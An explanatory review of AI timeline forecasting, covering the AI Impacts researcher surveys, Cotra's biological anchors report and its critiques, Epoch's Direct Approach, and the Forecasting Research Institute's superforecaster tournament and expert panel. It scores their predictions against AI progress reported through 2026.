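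The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is much larger. It was 69 years in 2023, from 2047 to 2116, and 56 years in 2024. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The team randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the two groups should have had about the same beliefs, so at least one of the dates is a poor guide to what AI researchers think.

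Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. When reading about occupations, some respondents may have thought only of physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. The occupation question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs. Thinking about a very hard case, often close to their own work, may have made them more cautious.

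Another result favours the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The support is weak because each answer covers a single area, and human-level performance in every area could take much longer.

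Adamczewski found that journalists and commentators reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later one for occupations, although AI Impacts gives both equal prominence. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 survey "full of contradictions".

### How the milestones turned out

AI Impacts also asks about specific tasks, and its 2023 survey covered 39. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The table includes tasks whose median forecast date has passed and tasks that AI achieved early.

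| Task | Median date (year of survey) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 (2016) | About on time: the program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 (2016) | Missed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016) | About on time: language models could do it for major languages by 2023 |
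| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Three years early: GPT-4 could do it in 2023 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 (2023) | Early: coding agents could do it by 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 (2016), by 2033 (2023) | Early: a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025, when the best student had scored 90 |
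| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 (2023) | About 19 years early, in 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023), 2054 (2024) | 28 years before the latest median, in September 2026 |

Forecasts about language were off by at most three years. The robotics forecast was too early, and the forecasts about advanced mathematics were decades too late. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it proved publishable theorems, but the theorems came first.

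Other long-range forecasts from 2023 are harder to score. Respondents gave 2040 as the date for AI to wire a new house, and that forecast has not been resolved. They gave 2042 for AI to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. An AI-written paper passed peer review for a conference workshop in 2025, but that is an easier test than the survey's.

The method also produces odd dates for tasks that AI can already do. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in its later surveys, whether or not AI had achieved them. A gamma curve that starts on the day of the survey can't put a milestone in the past, so the 2023 results give a future date for winning at poker, although Pluribus had done so four years earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but these forced future dates make that finding harder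 to interpret.

### The mathematics forecasts

The preprint describes the hardest mathematical task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose for the prize in 2000. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 the median date for AI to do this was about 2054. That was four years later than the 2023 respondents had expected, even though the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier.

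In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. Both are Millennium Prize problems. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

These results fit the wording of the survey closely. The task is to solve such problems, so it does not depend on the Clay Institute awarding its prize, which takes years under its rules. The wording is plural, and AI has now contributed to solving two of the problems. Unlike the definition of HLMI, the wording does not require the AI to work without human guidance. The survey counts a task as feasible once a laboratory could do it within a year, so the date to compare with 2054 might be as early as late 2025.

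The respondents' median estimate for this was about 29 years, and it took 21 months. The median does not show what probability they gave to such an early date, but if the chance had been the same every year, it would imply about 4% by September 2026. A forecaster who gave 4% to an event that happened would get a logarithmic score of 3.2, where lower is better, compared with 0.7 for one who gave 50%. The actual averaged curve may have given a higher probability than 4%, because a few respondents with very short timelines can raise its early part.

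Todd, who had followed AI closely, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Forecasting panels also underestimated progress in mathematics.

The forecast for publishable theorems failed in the same way. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. In June a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on problems from many fields. According to Scientific American, expert graders accepted a proof if a journal would ask only for minor revisions. That test alone wouldn't settle the question, because top journals also judge whether a theorem is interesting, but the 80-year-old conjecture clearly is.

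The forecasts for the contest, the theorems and the famous problems all depended on how quickly AI would learn to reason mathematically. A respondent who got that wrong would miss all three, so the three failures are not independent. They do not show that the date for HLMI is too late by as much, since HLMI also requires machines to do every kind of physical work.

### How far to trust the surveys

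Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The team writes to every author it can find at the chosen venues, so it doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. It keeps nearly all the questions the same, so a change in the answers can't be due to new wording. It also tests questions by having people think aloud as they answer. Another survey of AI researchers had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

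Critics still worry about low response rates. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for that subject can't have dominated the sample.

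The team's own checks suggest that non-response may have made the dates slightly too late. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, but were only 84% as likely as average to take part. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These staff may well expect faster progress. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the 1,334 staff in an internal Anthropic poll in August 2026 expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff see the newest systems first, but they also have a stake in the company's success.

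The respondents lack practice at forecasting, and a larger or more representative sample would not fix that. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and they count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own results. Averaging many guesses can cancel individual errors but not an error that most respondents share, such as their error about mathematics. Grace considers the figures rough estimates. She argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official.

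The December 2024 answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. A newer poll, which the news site Cybernews conducted online with 103 researchers in October 2026, is much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition is much easier to meet than the one for HLMI, so the poll can't show how far the AI Impacts date would have moved since 2024.

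## The biological anchors report and other forecasts from computing power

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive instead of asking researchers for a date. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and when somebody could afford that much. Training is the process of trial and error in which a system learns. Researchers measure the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

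### How much computation it would take

Cotra's main estimates start from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a computer doing about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could probably match it. Cotra assumed that AI would be less efficient and need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. Her central estimate was that a system of that size would need about 22 trillion (roughly 10¹³) attempts at a task to learn it. The training computation is the FLOP per second multiplied by the number of attempts and the length of each attempt in seconds.

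If an attempt lasts one second, the total is 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 1, or 10²⁹ FLOP. If it lasts about three hours (10⁴ seconds), the total is 10³³, and if it lasts 12 days (10⁶ seconds), it is 10³⁵.

Nobody knew which length was right. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), wrote that technical reviewers disputed this part of the report most. Writing an essay takes a person hours, but an AI that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that short task. It was unclear whether scientific research also breaks down into short tasks, so Cotra spread 65% of her probability over attempts lasting from seconds to years. She put another 25% on three other comparisons:

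- **A human lifetime (5%).** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **The genome (10%).** The system has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and learns from long attempts.
- **Evolution (10%).** Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have ever performed, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nearly all of this comes from tiny worms.

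Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, writes in *Grokking bioanchors*, its guide to the report, that the last 10% covers the possibility that all the comparisons are far too low.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra then projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of about 1% of American output.

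The table gives an example with rounded figures close to hers, in which algorithms improve twofold every three years. Each entry is an exponent of ten, so 17 means 10¹⁷, and the first three rows add up to the fourth.

| | 2020 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 17 | 18.8 | 20.6 |
| Dollars spent on one training run | 6.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
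| Affordable computation, in 2020 terms | 23.5 | 30.8 | 35.3 |

If a transformative system needs 10³⁵ FLOP, it first becomes affordable in 2049. In 2020 it would have cost a million trillion dollars (10³⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar), the same figure Karnofsky gives. Cotra repeated this calculation across her whole range of requirements to get a probability for each year instead of a single date.

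In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described the date when a transformative system becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. Arrival could come later, because somebody still has to build the system once they can pay for it, or earlier, because AI might transform the world by some cheaper route.

### The forecast and its revisions

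Cotra estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median date of about 2050. Karnofsky summarised the model for a general audience as giving a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. His own forecast was more cautious about the later dates because he also considered other evidence. He thought the model's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, because researchers might find a far more efficient route than brute-force training. He also thought the model overestimated how long the attempts during training would need to be.

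In August 2022 Cotra, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040. She now gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had several reasons:

- AI that automated most AI research would be enough, since it could then help to automate the rest of science.
- Such AI could probably learn from short attempts, because programming offers plenty of examples and quick feedback.
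- Computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she assumed.
- Profitable AI would attract more money and researchers, which her simple trend lines had left out.
- Larger systems had kept improving, when they might have stopped.

The first reason is a change in what she was forecasting, so part of the ten-year shift does not reflect faster progress. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

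Cotra has also underestimated progress in her recent short-range forecasts. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks to rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

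### Which input was wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander examined the report's inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. The measured figures below come from Epoch AI and mostly cover 2020 to 2025.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Measured growth per year |
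|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then 1.4-fold a year | About 2.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold |
| All inputs combined | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap in the last row, measured in powers of ten. Over six years, growth of 1.3-fold a year multiplies their efficiency by about 5, while threefold growth multiplies it by more than 700. Companies also lengthened their training runs each year, which Cotra had not modelled.

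Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one 2020 paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can work directly towards a known test, but not towards a system nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model and that many readers would want to change her number. Alexander points to later research showing that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

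In the example above, replacing the three-year halving time with the paper's 16 months brings the date forward from 2049 to 2040. Using the measured threefold growth instead brings it to 2034. Cotra's adjustment therefore added more error in this example (nine years) than the paper's own figure did (six years).

Marius Hobbhahn had already argued for a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He was right about the direction, but threefold annual growth means halving in under eight months. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for important inputs, which made the model overconfident. A range for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates. The published version gave a probability below 10% to dates as early as the median that Alexander considered current in 2026.

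Alexander writes that corrected inputs give a date of about 2030. He relies on a recalculation of a newer model, which Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), built on Cotra's. It adds the work that AI does on AI research before it can do everything, which brings the date forward. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, started from that model's date of about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy, and changed two things:

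| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch's measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs became too expensive, and arrived at an average of about 2030. But measured trends account for only about half of the shift to 2028. The rest depends on a judgment that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure Crox admits is hard to ground in data. Crox inferred from it that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP in efficiency-adjusted terms, where Davidson had assumed 10³⁶. The post-mortem therefore clearly shows that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but it is weaker evidence for the 2030 date. Crox's most aggressive scenario had full automation in 2026, which has not happened.

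### Do the anchors tell us anything about dates?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, arguing that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that equal amounts are no evidence of equal ability. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the objection, evolution and laboratory scientists design things so differently that the computation one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison between computers and the brain to predict, wrongly, that supercomputers would match human intelligence by about 2010. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s.

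David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's post-mortem, added a more specific criticism, which Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that human designs were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Few of these comparisons depend on how good AI was in 2020, so someone could have made almost the same estimate in 2000 or 2040 and presented it as a measure of the algorithms of the time.

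How much the anchors affect the predicted date depends on how fast the other inputs grow. The table extends the example to attempts of four different lengths.

| Length of one attempt | FLOP needed | Affordable at Cotra's rate for algorithms | Affordable at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10²⁹ | 2031 | 2026 |
| About 3 hours | 10³³ | 2041 | 2031 |
| 12 days | 10³⁵ | 2049 | 2034 |
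| About 4 months | 10³⁶ | 2053 | 2035 |

The choice of horizon length moves the date by 22 years at Cotra's rate, so Yudkowsky's complaint was serious, but it moves the date by only nine years at the measured rate. At the measured rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by little more than a year. The figures at the measured rate hold only if algorithms keep improving threefold a year and the true requirement lies in this range. Nobody can check the second condition until transformative AI arrives.

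Cotra's defenders reply that the method was never meant to name a year. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the report useful for setting limits. Even very demanding comparisons, such as evolution, put the necessary computation within reach this century. The model also splits one large guess into smaller ones that people can check separately. Because Cotra published her assumption about algorithms, Alexander could find the error and replace it without discarding the rest, which he couldn't have done with a survey respondent's bare "2050".

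Adjustable inputs also have a drawback, because a forecaster can change them until the answer looks reasonable. Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median by ten years, and simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons. She wrote that most of the changes came from further thought and discussion, not from events. Alexander doubts that she chose the original inputs to reach an acceptable date, since she knew of hardly any other research on algorithmic progress. Still, if different corrections can each move the date by a decade, the model can support a wide range of dates.

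The evidence to 2026 mostly favours Cotra on the question of new methods. Alexander finds that progress has kept following computing power fairly smoothly. The largest break came in 2024, when companies began to let systems reason for longer before answering, but he thinks it was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was right, however, that the 2050s were too late. He had argued that either current methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones, and so far the first seems more likely.

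### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecasting method based on measurements of AI systems rather than comparisons with the brain. Language models learn to predict the next word, and their errors shrink in a regular way as training computation grows. Part of the error can never disappear because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error measures how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a person's.

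If this remainder is 0.01 per word, in natural logarithmic units, the judge needs about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a machine wrote the text, because ln 100 is about 4.6. If more training cuts the remainder to 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600 words, the length of a short scientific paper. The model can then write whole papers that even an ideal judge would struggle to tell from human ones, so it can presumably do the intellectual work behind them. Epoch calculated the computation needed to reach that point and treated it as an upper limit, since a model might become transformative with less. Much as Cotra did, Epoch then projected spending, prices and algorithms to find when that computation would become affordable.

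The first published version had a median in the 2030s. Matthew Barnett, who helped develop the approach, had already obtained a median of 2037 from his own model, as he reports in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022).

The Direct Approach replaces the guess about the brain with a guess about how long a text has to be before imitating it counts as doing the work. It also assumes that prediction error will keep falling regularly far beyond the systems measured so far. And a model could imitate typical papers very well without making discoveries as good as those in the best papers. Newer forecasts rely more on how AI performs at research and programming. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

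## Superforecasters and the standing expert panel

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has put the same questions about AI to AI researchers and superforecasters. The researchers know more about AI than the superforecasters do, but seldom practise forecasting. Some of the two groups' forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

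### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made their forecasts in four stages: alone, in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, in mixed teams, and after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

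Many of the questions won't be resolved for decades, so the institute scored those with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. This encourages honesty if a forecaster's own view of the facts is her best guide to those answers, but it can also reward following the crowd.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports two sets of forecast dates, one for the philosopher Nick Bostrom publicly affirming that AGI exists and the other for "advanced AI". Advanced AI here means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile questioner, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

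| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine answered the one about advanced AI. Over the tournament, the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom moved closer together, while the spread among the AI experts tripled. With only five experts, one or two people changing their answers could triple the spread.

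Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next few months the institute surveyed the participants again, this time without prizes, and the answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters had given about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but they gave only 13% to AGI by 2070 when the institute asked directly. It defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave 3.8% to a year of world growth above 15% by 2070, and 3% to it happening by 2100. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. About 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years.

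### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The outcomes of four AI questions surprised nearly everyone. Three were about scores on MMLU, MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group assigned to these outcomes.

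| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that would apply if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so a single wrong belief could have produced every miss. The experts were also wrong in the same direction as the superforecasters.

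Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

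Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the current trend.

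The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust, so it compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so short-term accuracy did not indicate which side was right about AI risk. The test was weak because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. It also covered only the size of the risk, not the date of transformative AI.

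The deadline for the Bostrom question is 2030. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for the superforecasters' 1% and 2.4 for the AI experts' 9%. If he does not, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.09, and the superforecasters score slightly better.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament recorded people's beliefs during a single autumn. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same panel about once a month. Sarma and colleagues think this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show who revises their views well when new evidence arrives.

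*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Each wave has five or six questions, most with a detailed rule for deciding the answer. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

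Some groups were more likely to join the panel than others, which could bias the results. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences between the company staff who joined and those who declined.

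The panel's economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts. Individuals within each group differed widely. When asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or to help substantially in solving one, a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less. Across all the questions that allowed a range of answers, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between individuals and half from each person's own uncertainty.

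### When the panel expects AGI

The institute asked about AGI in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work without costing far more than they do. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did.

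The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement comes, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The dates for AGI, including the median of 2050, leave out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, and the chance before 2035 is well under 20%. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

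A date in the late 2050s is about fifteen years later than 2042, the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, even though HLMI also covers physical work and so should come later. Part of the gap may be the time it takes for a majority to agree. The superforecasters' views have changed a lot since the tournament, where they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Their wave 8 answers imply a little over a 40% chance of a panel majority by the same year. The comparison is rough because the people and the definitions differ.

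Panelists also forecast where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. They had done the same in the first wave, nine months earlier.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8, technology of the century | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | 11% | 8.5% |
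| Average expected level, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Average expected level, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

The two averages cover only people who answered both times. Across the whole expert panel, the probability that AI will matter at least as much as electricity (level 8 or above) rose from 63% in the first wave to 70% in wave 8, and the probability that it will matter at least as much as the printing press (level 9 or above) rose from 32% to 35%. Of the people who answered twice, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them.

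### Forecasts that events have overtaken

AI has already surpassed several of the panel's forecasts, although most of the deadlines are years away. The outcomes below come mainly from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, and from the institute's own posts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
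| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to | 20% chance by 2030 | Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Riemann hypothesis in November |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% by the end of 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
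| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecast for FrontierMath was far too low. When the panel answered, the best score was 19%, and only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd attributes part of the mistake to adding a fixed number of points each year instead of multiplying the score. While scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so adding points gives forecasts that are far too low.

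The experts' 20% for a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030 may not be far from the AI researchers' median date of 2054, though it looks better. If the chance was the same every month, the experts' forecast implies only 4% or 5% by September 2026, and the researchers' implies about the same.

Experts greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, which meets the median forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best models before it each solved one and together solved three different problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of 15. The experts had in effect expected about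 two of 15 by the end of 2026, so their forecast was far too low even with a generous allowance for luck.

The panel forecast the time horizon in wave 8, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours and wrote in October that the prediction seemed on track. The median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If the 80% horizon doubles only every seven months, as the 50% horizon did until 2025, it will reach 8 hours in early 2027.

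The panel also underestimated how much AI would be used at work, possibly because of a faulty baseline rather than too much caution. Murphy and colleagues had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, but the economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 therefore expected the share to double, whereas it grew by about two fifths on the revised figures. This means the panel probably overestimated the growth in AI use.

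Early scoring also favours those who expected fast progress, because a forecast for 2030 that was too low can be proved wrong in 2026, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. For example, the experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from well under 1%. That could turn out to be far too high, but it can't be counted as a miss yet. The tournament's questions and the one about work don't have this bias, because their dates have passed, and on those the forecasters also mostly underestimated AI.

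Superforecasters may also be losing their advantage over machines. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, and in wave 5 it asked the panel when AI would beat superforecasters on that test. The institute described the answers as bullish, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) called the full results more nuanced. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

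### Votes are not probabilities

The panel's best-known number, a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, was a mistake. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and can plan and book a good family holiday, but rarely solves a hard scientific problem in a new way. The moderate scenario falls between the two.

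Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each version best matched reality. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues reported these predicted vote shares as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) compared this to an election. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning, so her forecast vote share isn't her probability of winning. titotal then worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

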